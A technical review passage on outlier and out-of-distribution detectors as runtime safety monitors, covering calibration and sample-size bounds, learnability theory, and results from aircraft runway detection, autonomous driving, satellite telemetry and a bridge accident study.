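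A calibration set is also less informative than its size suggests when successive inputs are dependent. An hour of landing images contains 36,000 frames, but if they all come from one clear afternoon, they provide little information about the scores on a hazy morning. Engineers can instead treat each flight as one unit, recording the highest score from each of 99 normal flights and setting the threshold at the largest of these. If flights are exchangeable, a new normal flight has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding the threshold, however closely its images resemble one another.

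Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts to drift while the system runs. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict whether a car will break a safety rule, such as keeping clear of obstacles. The method gives a range for the future safety margin and later checks whether the actual margin fell inside it. After each check, it updates the permitted error rate:

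δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target error rate, δₜ is the rate currently in use, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An error lowers δₜ, which widens the next range. Over T steps, the average error rate differs from δ by at most (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ)/(Tγ), whatever the data. With a target of 1%, a step size of 0.005 and ten checks a second, this limit is about 0.55 percentage points after an hour.

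The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a 1% error rate over an hour could mean 36 seconds of continuous errors. Wider ranges also cause more false alarms on unfamiliar data, so Lin and colleagues combine the method with incremental learning, which adds predictors as new conditions arise.

The same update is risky for an outlier detector, because the detector usually gets no feedback on whether an alarm was false. If an engineer counts every alarm as an error to keep the alarm rate at 1%, then with the settings above, two consecutive alarms lower the permitted rate from 1% to 0.01%, and a third takes it below zero. The monitor then raises no alarms for nearly ten seconds, even if the hazard is still there.

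### How many hazards does a test need?

A bound on the miss rate requires hazardous test cases. If a detector misses 5% of hazards, the chance that it catches 59 independent cases in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A test with 59 hazards and no misses therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. A test with 58 hazards is slightly too small, because the chance is then 5.1%, above the 5% that this confidence level allows.

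The table gives the number of cases needed at 95% confidence.

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The engineers have to choose the number of cases before the test. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good, the stated confidence no longer applies.

At one hazard per million images, the landing camera would have to run continuously for about 68 days to record 59 hazards. In practice it would take longer, because 59 images of the same fog bank count as roughly one independent case. Engineers can stage or simulate hazards, but Hodge and colleagues point out that some data for safety-critical systems are too dangerous or too expensive to collect.

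The test cases must also represent the hazards that will occur in operation. A detector that catches 59 stuck valves may still miss every failing bearing. To show a miss rate below 5% for each of ten kinds of hazard separately, engineers need 590 cases, 59 of each kind. They need more for 95% confidence in all ten claims together.

### Estimating misses without labels

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows that a miss-rate guarantee is possible without labelled hazards, given enough other information. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that, with high probability over the choice of training data, the miss rate is at most slightly above its target.

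Their method uses a clean data set and an unlabelled one that contains a share η of anomalies. For any threshold, let F₀ be the share of clean scores below it, Fₘ the share of mixed scores below it, and Fₐ the share of anomalies below it, which is the miss rate. Since the mixed data consist of normal inputs and anomalies, Fₘ = (1 − η)F₀ + ηFₐ, and therefore

Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − η)F₀)/η.

Suppose η is 10%, and 99% of clean scores and 89.6% of mixed scores lie below a threshold. The estimated miss rate is (0.896 − 0.9 × 0.99)/0.1, or 5%. The method chooses the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is within the target.

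Dividing by η magnifies small errors. If the true value of Fₘ is 90.1% instead of 89.6%, the miss rate is 10%. When η is 1%, the same half-point error changes the estimate by 50 percentage points. The amount of data needed therefore grows with 1/η². Keeping the miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence requires about 315,000 inputs in each data set when η is 10%, and about 35 million when it is 1%, according to the formula of Liu and colleagues.

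The formula is cautious, but detection can fall well short of the target when data sets are small. In tests with an isolation forest and a detection target of 98%, the method caught 71% of anomalies on average with 100 inputs per set and 1% anomalies. With 10,000 inputs per set, it caught 93% at the same anomaly rate and 97.5% when the rate was 10%.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The inputs in each data set are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the clean set really is clean.
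- The engineers know η or an upper bound on it.
- Future anomalies come from the same distribution as those in the mixed data, although their share may change.
- If the engineers use only an upper bound, anomalies must tend to score higher than normal inputs.

The third condition fails when a new kind of fault appears or an attacker adapts to the detector. Overstating η is safe but can cause many more false alarms. In tests on six data sets, overstating it by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by between 1 and 33.6 percentage points. In a later journal article, Liu and colleagues tried nine ways of estimating η when no upper bound is available.

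The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. If anomalies score no higher than normal inputs, a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies also raises alarms on 95% of normal inputs.

### A guarantee for rare patterns

In *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2016) prove a guarantee that does not require knowing the share of anomalies, but it applies to rare inputs in general, not specifically to hazards. They define a pattern as a region of the input space, such as a box created when an isolation forest divides the data. A pattern's relative density is its share of the data divided by its share of the volume.

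Given enough training data, the algorithm flags every input that lies in some pattern with a relative density of at most τ. It accepts every input whose patterns all have a relative density above τ + ε, and may flag or accept the inputs in between. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data.

The training inputs must be independent draws from one distribution, and the set of patterns must be finite or have limited complexity. For a finite set H of patterns, a sufficient number of inputs is

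N = (2/(ε²U²)) ln(2|H|/δ),

where U is the smallest pattern's share of the volume. With 1,000 patterns, ε = 0.1, U = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 21 million. For infinite sets, the number depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the patterns can separate in every possible way. For boxes it is only twice the number of features, which sounds encouraging for machines with many sensors. But a box that covers half the range of each of 20 channels fills about a millionth of the volume, and the bound grows with 1/U².

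Real detectors need much less data than this worst case requires. On three benchmark data sets, Siddiqui and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at around 1,024 training inputs. On space shuttle data, however, one of their scores became steadily worse at finding the labelled anomalies as the training set grew. They attribute this to a mismatch between rare patterns and the anomalies of interest.

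### When is detection learnable at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study whether a method trained only on normal data can work for a collection of possible pairs of normal and foreign distributions. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the method's error on every pair approaches the lowest error its type of model can achieve. They prove that detection is not learnable if the collection includes all possible pairs.

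One obstacle is overlap. Learnability requires that, for any share π of foreign inputs,

min R = (1 − π) min R_in + π min R_out,

where R is the overall error, and R_in and R_out are the errors on normal and foreign inputs. In other words, some model has to do as well as possible on both at once.

Suppose normal pressures are spread evenly between 0 and 10 bar and faulty ones between 8 and 12. Accepting everything gives no errors on normal inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on faulty ones, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is above zero because a fifth of normal readings and half of faulty ones fall between 8 and 10 bar, where every rule makes errors. Accepting readings in that range gives fewer errors if 10% of inputs are faulty, but rejecting them gives fewer if half are. The better choice therefore depends on the share of faulty inputs, which can't be determined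 from normal training data.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when normal and foreign inputs never overlap. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also give conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when only a limited number of normal distributions are possible. They conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to commonly used metrics and again proves several impossibility results.

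Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a finite training set always leaves gaps, any of which might contain a hazard if foreign inputs can lie arbitrarily close to normal ones. Detection becomes learnable if foreign inputs always stay more than a known distance τ from all normal ones. If the range of normal inputs also has a known limit, engineers can calculate in advance how much data they need.

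Under that condition, Garov and Chaudhuri's method amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold τ. It never misses a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. For example, if normal temperatures lie between 20 and 90 °C and dangerous ones above 100 °C, a threshold of 10 °C is enough. The condition fails for an idle engine at 85 °C if the detector receives only the temperature, but it may hold if the detector also receives the load.

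## Are unusual inputs the dangerous ones in aircraft and cars?

Some unusual inputs are dangerous, but an outlier detector can identify unusual inputs well and still miss most of a model's errors. On ordinary landing images, one simple density-type monitor detected errors about as often as random rejection. In driving simulations, a monitor trained on collisions detected about three to four times as many dangerous moments as an anomaly detector with the same inputs.

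### Four combinations

An input can be usual or unusual, and the model's answer to it can be right or wrong.

| Input | Answer | Landing example | Driving example | Perfect novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Right | The network finds a runway on a clear day | The network detects a car ahead in daylight | Accepts, correctly |
| Usual | Wrong | On another clear day, the network puts the box on a taxiway | On an ordinary street, the network overlooks a stopped car | Accepts, a miss |
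| Unusual | Right | The image is grainy, but the box is in the right place | The first snowy street since training, with every car detected | Rejects, a false alarm |
| Unusual | Wrong | The image is so grainy that the network finds no runway | The network takes an overturned lorry for open road | Rejects, correctly |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should look for the model's errors and that novelty is only a proxy for them. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it answers correctly:

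D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the right answer. An ideal monitor rejects everything outside this set and nothing inside it. The scope belongs to one particular network. Retraining can therefore change which inputs the monitor should reject, even if the training data stay the same.

One objection to out-of-distribution detection is that "unusual" has no clear boundary. When researchers brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. Researchers have to choose the step at which the photographs count as out-of-distribution, and that choice affects how good a detector looks.

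Agreeing on a boundary would not solve the problem. The network was wrong on 6.3% of the original photographs. Benchmarks normally count such test images as in-distribution, so a perfect novelty detector would flag none of these errors.

Unusualness is a better proxy for error when the input belongs to a new class. A network trained to recognise only cats and dogs can't classify a frog correctly, so rejecting the frog never discards a correct answer. This doesn't remove the network's errors on cats and dogs.

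Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance on internal features, on 27 sets of unusual images and two types of network. They report that very good novelty detection can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by novelty detection does not identify the best one for catching errors. They also found that a monitor improves if engineers first remove the training images that the network gets wrong, because the monitor otherwise learns to treat those errors as normal.

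### The case for caution

Guérin and colleagues say that errors are easy to measure, because researchers can run the network on labelled test sets. This is true only for conditions the test sets cover.

Suppose a network finds the runway in 98% of test images. That figure applies only to images like those in the test. If volcanic ash covers the next runway, the network may still locate it correctly, but the 98% is no evidence that it will. Because nobody can show beforehand that answers outside the tested conditions will be right, a cautious designer would have the system reject them, including those that happen to be correct.

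*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) supports the premise that unusual inputs are the dangerous ones. It argues that no data set can cover every feasible view of a runway, so a model may make unforeseen errors on any new input. Taken literally, this would justify rejecting every new image, since each one differs from the training images in some way. It also calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and proposes a definition based on whether one can rely on the model's predictions.

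How readily a system should reject unusual inputs depends on what happens after a rejection. If pilots still have three nautical miles in which to take over, rejecting a good runway position does little harm. But a car that brakes hard on a motorway whenever it sees an odd-looking lorry creates a new hazard.

### Runway detection in ordinary conditions

Dario and colleagues measured both the errors their landing monitors caught and the correct results the monitors rejected. They removed the training images that fell outside their approach limits, then split the rest into 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They then adapted YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network, to find runways.

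The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway. A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. The usual threshold is 50%, so some of the boxes counted as errors still cover much of the runway.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (They also report that it found 78.1% of runways, which would mean errors on at least 21.9% of images, so the two figures do not quite agree.)

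They compared three monitors:

- The design-domain monitor is the rule-based check on position and attitude.
- The outlier detector is the tail check on four image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges. Its probability curves are beta distributions, which are flexible curves on a bounded range.
- The model-scope monitor records the network's last internal values for correct detections in the training images, groups them and draws a box around each group. It rejects a new detection whose values fall outside every box.

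Safety gain is the share of all images on which the network makes an error and the monitor rejects it. Residual hazard is the share on which the monitor accepts an error, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct result. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. Here, a safety gain of 4% means that the monitor rejects a fifth of the network's errors.

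Dario and colleagues did not calculate the last column of the table. A monitor that rejects a share r of images at random catches, on average, r times the error rate.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Outlier detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
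| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

The outlier detector rejects 19.1% of the images, made up of 4.1% that the network misclassifies and 15.0% that it classifies correctly. The network misclassifies 20.2% of all images, so rejecting the same number at random would be expected to catch misclassified images amounting to 3.9% of the total. The detector therefore catches about five more errors than random rejection in 2,212 images, which is within chance variation. The network is wrong on 19.9% of the images the detector accepts.

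The model-scope monitor does clearly better. The network is wrong on about 38% of the images this monitor rejects, compared with 21% of those the outlier detector rejects. But even with all three monitors, which together reject 41% of the images, the network is wrong on 17.7% of the rest.

Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker support than it sounds, because three monitors that rejected errors independently at the same individual rates would have a combined gain of about 10.2%, slightly more than the 9.7% observed. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

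The outlier detector may have rejected so many images because it was trained on only 22 runways and then tested on 79 new ones. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in tabular data from new people and machines. The test set also included approaches outside the limits, which Dario and colleagues had removed from the training set.

This result comes from a detector that checks four image properties one at a time. A kNN score or an isolation forest could give different results.

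### Runway detection in noise, fog and frost

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same, so the design-domain monitor could not detect the change. The table shows some of the outlier detector's results, with the sum of safety gain and availability cost in the last column.

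| Images | Network wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Noise, small | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 19.9% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 78.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |
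| Frosted blur, large | 40.7% | 28.4% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 71.7% |

With large noise, the detector catches every error because it rejects every image. It also rejects almost all images with small noise, although the network is still right on 68% of those images.

Fog and frosted blur show that how unusual an image is can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The detector scores images with medium fog as very unusual, but the network's error rate rises only from 20.2% to 26.1%. Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the error rate, yet the detector rejects about the same share of images as in clear conditions and misses 85% of the errors.

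Within any one of these conditions, the detector does about as well as random rejection. It is useful because it can detect that conditions have changed. If half the images were uncorrupted and half had large noise, it would catch errors on 43% of all images, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would catch errors on 30%. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often such conditions occur and whether they affect the four properties.

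Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. A better reason for rejecting inputs with fog is that their design domain excludes it, so the system should not be operating there. Rejecting inputs with slight sensor noise is harder to justify, because it could make the system unavailable for a whole flight even though the network still gave mostly correct results.

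With large noise, the model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images, while randomly rejecting the same number would have caught 10.8%. This may be because the monitor examines the internal values behind each detected box, so it may have nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. Dario and colleagues recommend using the outlier detector first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the model-scope monitor on the rest.

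### A density score and a balancing pole

A system can stay safe even when one of its components makes an error. Lin and colleagues show this with a standard control problem in which a small neural network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The system is safe while the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre.

Researchers tested a pole-balancing controller in simulation, changing the gravity, the pole's length and its mass, with 100 runs at each setting. They used a kernel density estimate to score how closely each 20-step run resembled runs from the training environment. The likelihood peaked at the training setting and dropped sharply elsewhere, but the pole stayed safely upright at many of the other settings. On average, the controller performed well when the mass changed and less well under stronger gravity. A monitor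 with a strict density threshold would have stopped the controller in many cases where it was keeping the pole upright.

Their alternative predicts the hazard directly. A neural network uses the last five states of a car to predict the next five. The monitor then calculates the safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the required distance. It raises an alarm if the margin is below a limit, which is continually updated using adaptive conformal prediction.

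The tests used a simulated small-scale racing car in a corridor and a simulated race car in traffic. The table compares the plain prediction with the full method, which trains additional predictors on situations where earlier predictions were poor. "Caught" is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicts, and "correct" is the share of alarms followed by a violation.

| Unfamiliar condition | Plain prediction: caught | Plain prediction: correct | Full method: caught | Full method: correct |
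|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 21 laser range readings missing | 48% | 100% | 94% | 76% |
| Strong noise in the range readings | 79% | 97% | 98% | 79% |
| Five other cars instead of one | 82% | 71% | 98% | 59% |

Hazard prediction still has difficulty with familiar inputs. In the corridor under training conditions, plain prediction caught only 40% of violations. Adding adaptive conformal prediction raised this to 90%, but only 56% of the alarms were then correct.

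The comparison with outlier detectors is also incomplete, because Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the map, the car's state and every obstacle without error. In a real car, that information comes from sensors and perception networks, whose failures are a main reason for using an outlier detector. An outlier detector could check the sensor data while the hazard predictor checks where the car is going.

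### The same signals with and without collision labels

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) made a more direct comparison in *EvoEye*. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator and recorded the messages its perception, prediction, planning and control modules exchanged. They trained their own monitor on labelled recordings to predict a collision within three seconds.

They also built an anomaly detector that received the same messages. It was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. They trained it only on moments without collisions and used the reconstruction error as the outlier score. For further comparison, they used two rule-based monitors. Time to collision estimates how soon two vehicles will meet, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates whether the car is keeping safe distances.

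The table shows the share of dangerous moments each monitor caught when its threshold was set to target a false-alarm rate of 5%. A moment is dangerous if a collision follows within three seconds.

| Monitor | Highway: caught | Highway: AUROC | Intersection: caught | Intersection: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0.56 | 35% | 0.86 |
| RSS | 0% | 0.60 | 2% | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder | 11% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.71 |
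| EvoEye | 49% | 0.77 | 65% | 0.92 |

The autoencoder was only a little better than chance on the highway, where other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly. Cheng and colleagues point out that a collision can result from how the modules interact, even when no individual input or module looks anomalous. The labels let EvoEye learn which combinations precede a crash.

EvoEye's advantage depends on having examples of the relevant hazard. Its training recordings included 36 collisions on the highway and 137 at the intersection, and the tests used the same two road situations with different speeds, positions and timings. The tests therefore do not show how EvoEye would handle a kind of collision missing from its training recordings, which is when engineers would normally use an unsupervised detector.

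Results for whole drives can make both monitors look better than they are. On the highway, the autoencoder raised at least one alarm in 24 of the 25 drives that ended in a collision, but its reported precision of 32.4% implies that it also raised one in all 50 drives without a collision. EvoEye raised an alarm in all 25 collision drives and, by the same calculation, in 42 of the 50 safe ones. A drive contains hundreds of frames, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame will usually produce at least one false alarm.

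EvoEye can also search the simulator for situations where its predictions are wrong and then train on them. Adding these situations improved its results on previously missed dangerous moments more than adding random ones did. Engineers could search for a novelty detector's misses in the same way if the simulator reproduces the hazard.

### Unsafe plans in ordinary scenes

A car's own planned path can put it in danger. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that uses camera images to produce a short written explanation and a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. They checked 150 plans by hand and found that 100 had reliable explanations, meaning the explanation fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Nine of those 100 plans had unsafe paths.

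They tried two autoencoders that score camera images by reconstruction error, trained on 125,969 images from other scenes. They also tried a rule that raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach in two seconds. Their own monitor uses a language model to check whether the written explanation agrees with the path, given the path's position relative to the lane.

The table shows how many plans each monitor flagged. The result for the authors' monitor is with Claude Opus 5.5, the language model that raised the fewest false alarms. The last column comes from a separate set of 15 unsafe plans in hazardous or unusual scenes.

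| Monitor | Unsafe plans (of 9) | Safe plans (of 91) | Unsafe plans in difficult scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Single-layer autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Agreement of explanation and path | 7 | 18 | 7 |

A detector that receives only the camera image can't tell a safe plan from an unsafe one in the same scene, because both get the same score. The autoencoders flagged very few plans in the difficult scenes, so they did not reliably detect unusual surroundings either.

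Nine unsafe plans are too few for precise comparisons. A detector that catches none of them could still have a detection rate of up to about 28%, at 95% confidence.

The agreement monitor was also used only after people had removed the third of plans with unreliable explanations, a step that would be missing in a car on the road. An explanation that wrongly describes a lane as free can agree perfectly with a path into another car. Even among the plans with reliable explanations, two of the nine unsafe paths matched their explanations, so checking for agreement could not be expected to catch them.

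### Errors that matter

A monitor can also go wrong by treating every model error as equally serious. A perception network is more likely to cause a crash by missing a stopped car straight ahead than by missing a parked car on the far side of the road.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tested monitors on both kinds of error, using street images from the public BDD100K collection and a larger YOLO network. Their monitor learns fuzzy rules, under which an image can partly belong to a category. The rules link weather, scene, time of day and image quality to whether the network overlooked an object. The monitor learns them from labelled errors, so it is not an unsupervised outlier detector.

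Salvi and colleagues' figures support their claim that their fuzzy monitor kept the system available, but not their claim that it improved safety more than the alternatives. Across all overlooked objects, the monitor had a safety gain of 1.8% and an availability cost of 1.4%, compared with 20.2% and 23.6% for random rejection. It rejected far fewer images, and a somewhat larger share of its rejections were real errors, but it missed most errors.

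When only hazardous errors counted, its safety gain was zero. A monitor based on a neural network caught most of these errors but also rejected 77% of images without one. Salvi and colleagues attribute their low gain to having already excluded conditions in which the network was unreliable, which left little to catch. The test contained only about a dozen hazardous images by this measure, too few to rank the monitors with confidence.

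### What this means for kNN, LOF and isolation forests

None of these six studies tested a kNN score, LOF or an isolation forest. The nearest equivalents are the Mahalanobis distance that Guérin and colleagues tested and the kernel density estimate for the balancing pole. Sun and colleagues obtained strong results with deep kNN, but they measured how many unfamiliar images it catches, not whether unusual inputs are the dangerous ones.

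Some of the findings apply regardless of the scoring formula. A kNN score computed from camera images alone would miss an unsafe plan, just as an autoencoder would. Other findings depend on the detector. Medium frosted blur might leave brightness and edges within their normal ranges but produce an unusual combination of the two. Checking each property separately would miss this, but kNN might detect it.

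Dario and colleagues have published their code, so engineers could test this by replacing the tail checks with a kNN score on the same four numbers. If they set its threshold to reject 19.1% of the ordinary images, it would have to catch errors on clearly more than 3.9% of all the ordinary images to beat random rejection.

Deep kNN uses the network's internal features, so Dario and colleagues would class it as a model-scope monitor. An anomaly in those features can come from the image or from the network's misreading of it. Dario and colleagues' own model-scope monitor did better than chance on ordinary images and worse than chance with large noise, so a test of deep kNN should include both. The engineers should follow the advice of Guérin and colleagues and store only the features of training images that the network handles correctly. Otherwise, a new error that resembles an old one will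 have a near neighbour and a low anomaly score.

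## What have these detectors caught and missed in satellites, infrastructure and medicine?

In recordings from satellites, a bridge and hospitals, outlier detectors found many of the events that experts had labelled, but often raised far too many false alarms. In some tests, they were better at finding harmless events than harmful ones. In one satellite test, the detector with the best score found 94% of the labelled events but none of the real anomalies.

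### What satellite operators want

Telemetry is the measurements that a satellite sends to the ground. Simple software warns operators when a value leaves fixed limits or matches a known fault pattern, but operators usually have to find subtler problems by hand. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) released recordings from three European Space Agency (ESA) missions to give researchers a realistic test. The benchmark uses two of the missions and leaves out the third, mainly because its anomalies were few and easy to find and its data had many gaps.

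| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 76 | 100 |
| Channels monitored for anomalies | 58 | 47 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Communication gaps | 4 | 0 |

In the benchmark, an anomaly is an unplanned, unwanted change, such as a hardware failure, a micrometeorite impact or an unexpected disturbance of the satellite's orientation. A rare nominal event is unusual but planned or expected, such as a manoeuvre or a calibration. Operators want an alarm for every anomaly but accept at most one for each kind of rare nominal event, the first time it occurs. The benchmark therefore labels the two separately, which few other benchmarks do.

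Operations engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled the events together. They started from ESA's anomaly reports, then ran detection algorithms to look for events missing from the reports. Any event that neither the people nor the algorithms found has no label, so the detectors' true miss rates may be higher than the reported ones. The researchers also hid the channel names and stretched the timelines by an undisclosed factor, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous each anomaly was or how many false alarms a detector raised per day.

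The engineers' top requirement was avoiding false alarms while still finding the anomalies, because false alarms take work to investigate and discourage operators from using the system. Their second was identifying the affected subsystems and channels, and their third was raising only one alarm per anomaly. Precise timing matters less on the ground.

For the top requirement, Kotowski and colleagues use a corrected precision,

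P = TP/(TP + FP) × TNR,

where TP is the number of events found, FP is the number of false detections and TNR is the share of normal time without an alarm. Without the last factor, a detector could get a perfect precision by raising one endless alarm, which would overlap every event. They combine P with R, the share of events found, into a single score:

F0.5 = 1.25PR/(0.25P + R).

This score gives more weight to precision than to finding every event.

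### Events found and false alarms

Kotowski and colleagues trained the detectors on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half. They ran each test twice, once on all channels and once on a small group of related ones. They fitted the two neural-network detectors and the simple limit in the table below only to normal data, and the other four detectors to data that still contained anomalies.

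The windowed isolation forest scores 17 consecutive readings together. The kNN score is the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The simple limit raises an alarm when any channel is more than five standard deviations from its mean. Telemanom, a neural network developed at NASA, forecasts the next readings and scores the forecast error. Its "pruned" version ignores small errors.

Each cell gives the share of events found, followed by the corrected precision. Events include both anomalies and rare nominal events.

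| Detector | Mission 1, 6 channels | Mission 1, all channels | Mission 2, 11 channels | Mission 2, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 59%, under 0.1% | 96%, under 0.1% | 91%, 5.5% | 82%, 1.6% |
| Isolation forest | 59%, under 0.1% | 97%, under 0.1% | 97%, 56% | 90%, 2.2% |
| Windowed isolation forest | 74%, under 0.1% | out of memory | 94%, 95% | 75%, 3.4% |
| kNN | 75%, under 0.1% | out of memory | 100%, under 0.1% | out of memory |
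| Five standard deviations | 17%, 29% | 76%, 0.2% | 100%, 6.1% | 97%, 20% |
| Telemanom | 89%, 15% | 95%, 0.7% | 99%, 19% | 99%, 5.2% |
| Telemanom, pruned | 42%, 99.9% | 87%, 5.0% | 54%, 98% | 96%, 5.8% |

On Mission 1, all four classical outlier detectors raised too many false alarms to be usable. Kotowski and colleagues blame noise and changes in how often the satellite sampled its sensors. The high shares of events found overstate how well the detectors worked, because many events last hours or days and one alarm at any point during an event counts as finding it, so a detector that raises alarms constantly will find many events by chance.

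On six channels of Mission 1, pruned Telemanom has an F0.5 of 0.79 and the unpruned version 0.18, although the unpruned version finds twice as many events. F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall, which makes sense for an uncrewed satellite whose operators have time to investigate. That weighting would be harder to defend where one miss can kill somebody, and Kotowski and colleagues note that users can change it.

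### Manoeuvres instead of anomalies

The detectors rank very differently when only real anomalies count. The table gives the share of these anomalies that each detector found. Mission 1 had 29 anomalies in the six-channel test and 55 in the all-channel test. Mission 2 had at most nine, so its percentages are rough.

| Detector | Mission 1, 6 channels | Mission 1, all channels | Mission 2, 11 channels | Mission 2, all channels |
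|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 38% | 96% | 0% | 67% |
| Isolation forest | 41% | 95% | 100% | 67% |
| Windowed isolation forest | 55% | – | 0% | 50% |
| kNN | 45% | – | 100% | – |
| Five standard deviations | 24% | 82% | 100% | 17% |
| Telemanom | 93% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Telemanom, pruned | 86% | 91% | 0% | 100% |

In the 11-channel test on Mission 2, the windowed isolation forest had the best F0.5 for all events, 0.949, but found none of the anomalies. It detected planned events, many of which cause large, sudden changes in the signal. The ordinary isolation forest found every anomaly in this test, but with a precision of 0.4%, or roughly 250 detections for each anomaly. In the test on all Mission 2 channels, the simple limit had the best F0.5 but found only 17% of the anomalies.

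On six channels of Mission 1, pruned Telemanom found 25 of the 29 anomalies with almost no false alarms and ignored nearly all of the 36 rare nominal events, which is close to what the operators want. But the researchers chose its cut-off by looking at the errors in the training data of both missions, and they call the choice highly subjective. With the same cut-off, it missed every anomaly in the 11-channel test on Mission 2.

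An operator could add the readings from a harmless event to a nearest-neighbour detector's stored training data so that later events of the same kind get low scores. This would be unsafe for resets, because a reset that the operators commanded is a rare nominal event but one without a command is an anomaly, and the sensor readings may look the same in both cases. The detector would need the commands as an input to tell them apart.

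### An accident on a bridge

Public test data for infrastructure often cover short periods. Kotowski and colleagues mention SWaT and WADI, two datasets from water-treatment systems that researchers often use to compare detectors. These datasets contain tens of channels recorded over several days, which is too short to include seasonal changes or much equipment ageing.

In *Detecting the Unexpected*, Jaiswal, Hellum and Heiberg (2026) looked for an accident in 11 days of sensor data from a Norwegian bridge, recorded in August 2025. Two devices mounted about 70 metres apart beneath the bridge each measured acceleration in three directions and the strain on the metal beams five times a second, giving eight features in total. Before the search, the researchers reduced the recordings to one value per minute, or about 15,800 rows.

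They compared three detectors:

- An isolation forest of 1,000 trees produced five clear peaks in its outlier score, none of them at the time of the accident.
- An autoencoder also produced five peaks and missed the accident.
- A detector based on DBSCAN, a method that groups closely packed points into clusters, had a pronounced peak at the right time.

DBSCAN itself only sorts points into clusters and outliers. Jaiswal and colleagues ranked the points by their distance to nearby points, so the successful detector was in effect a nearest-neighbour score. The accident may have produced readings in a gap between normal ones, where isolation forests detect outliers poorly. This could explain the difference, but the study did not test it.

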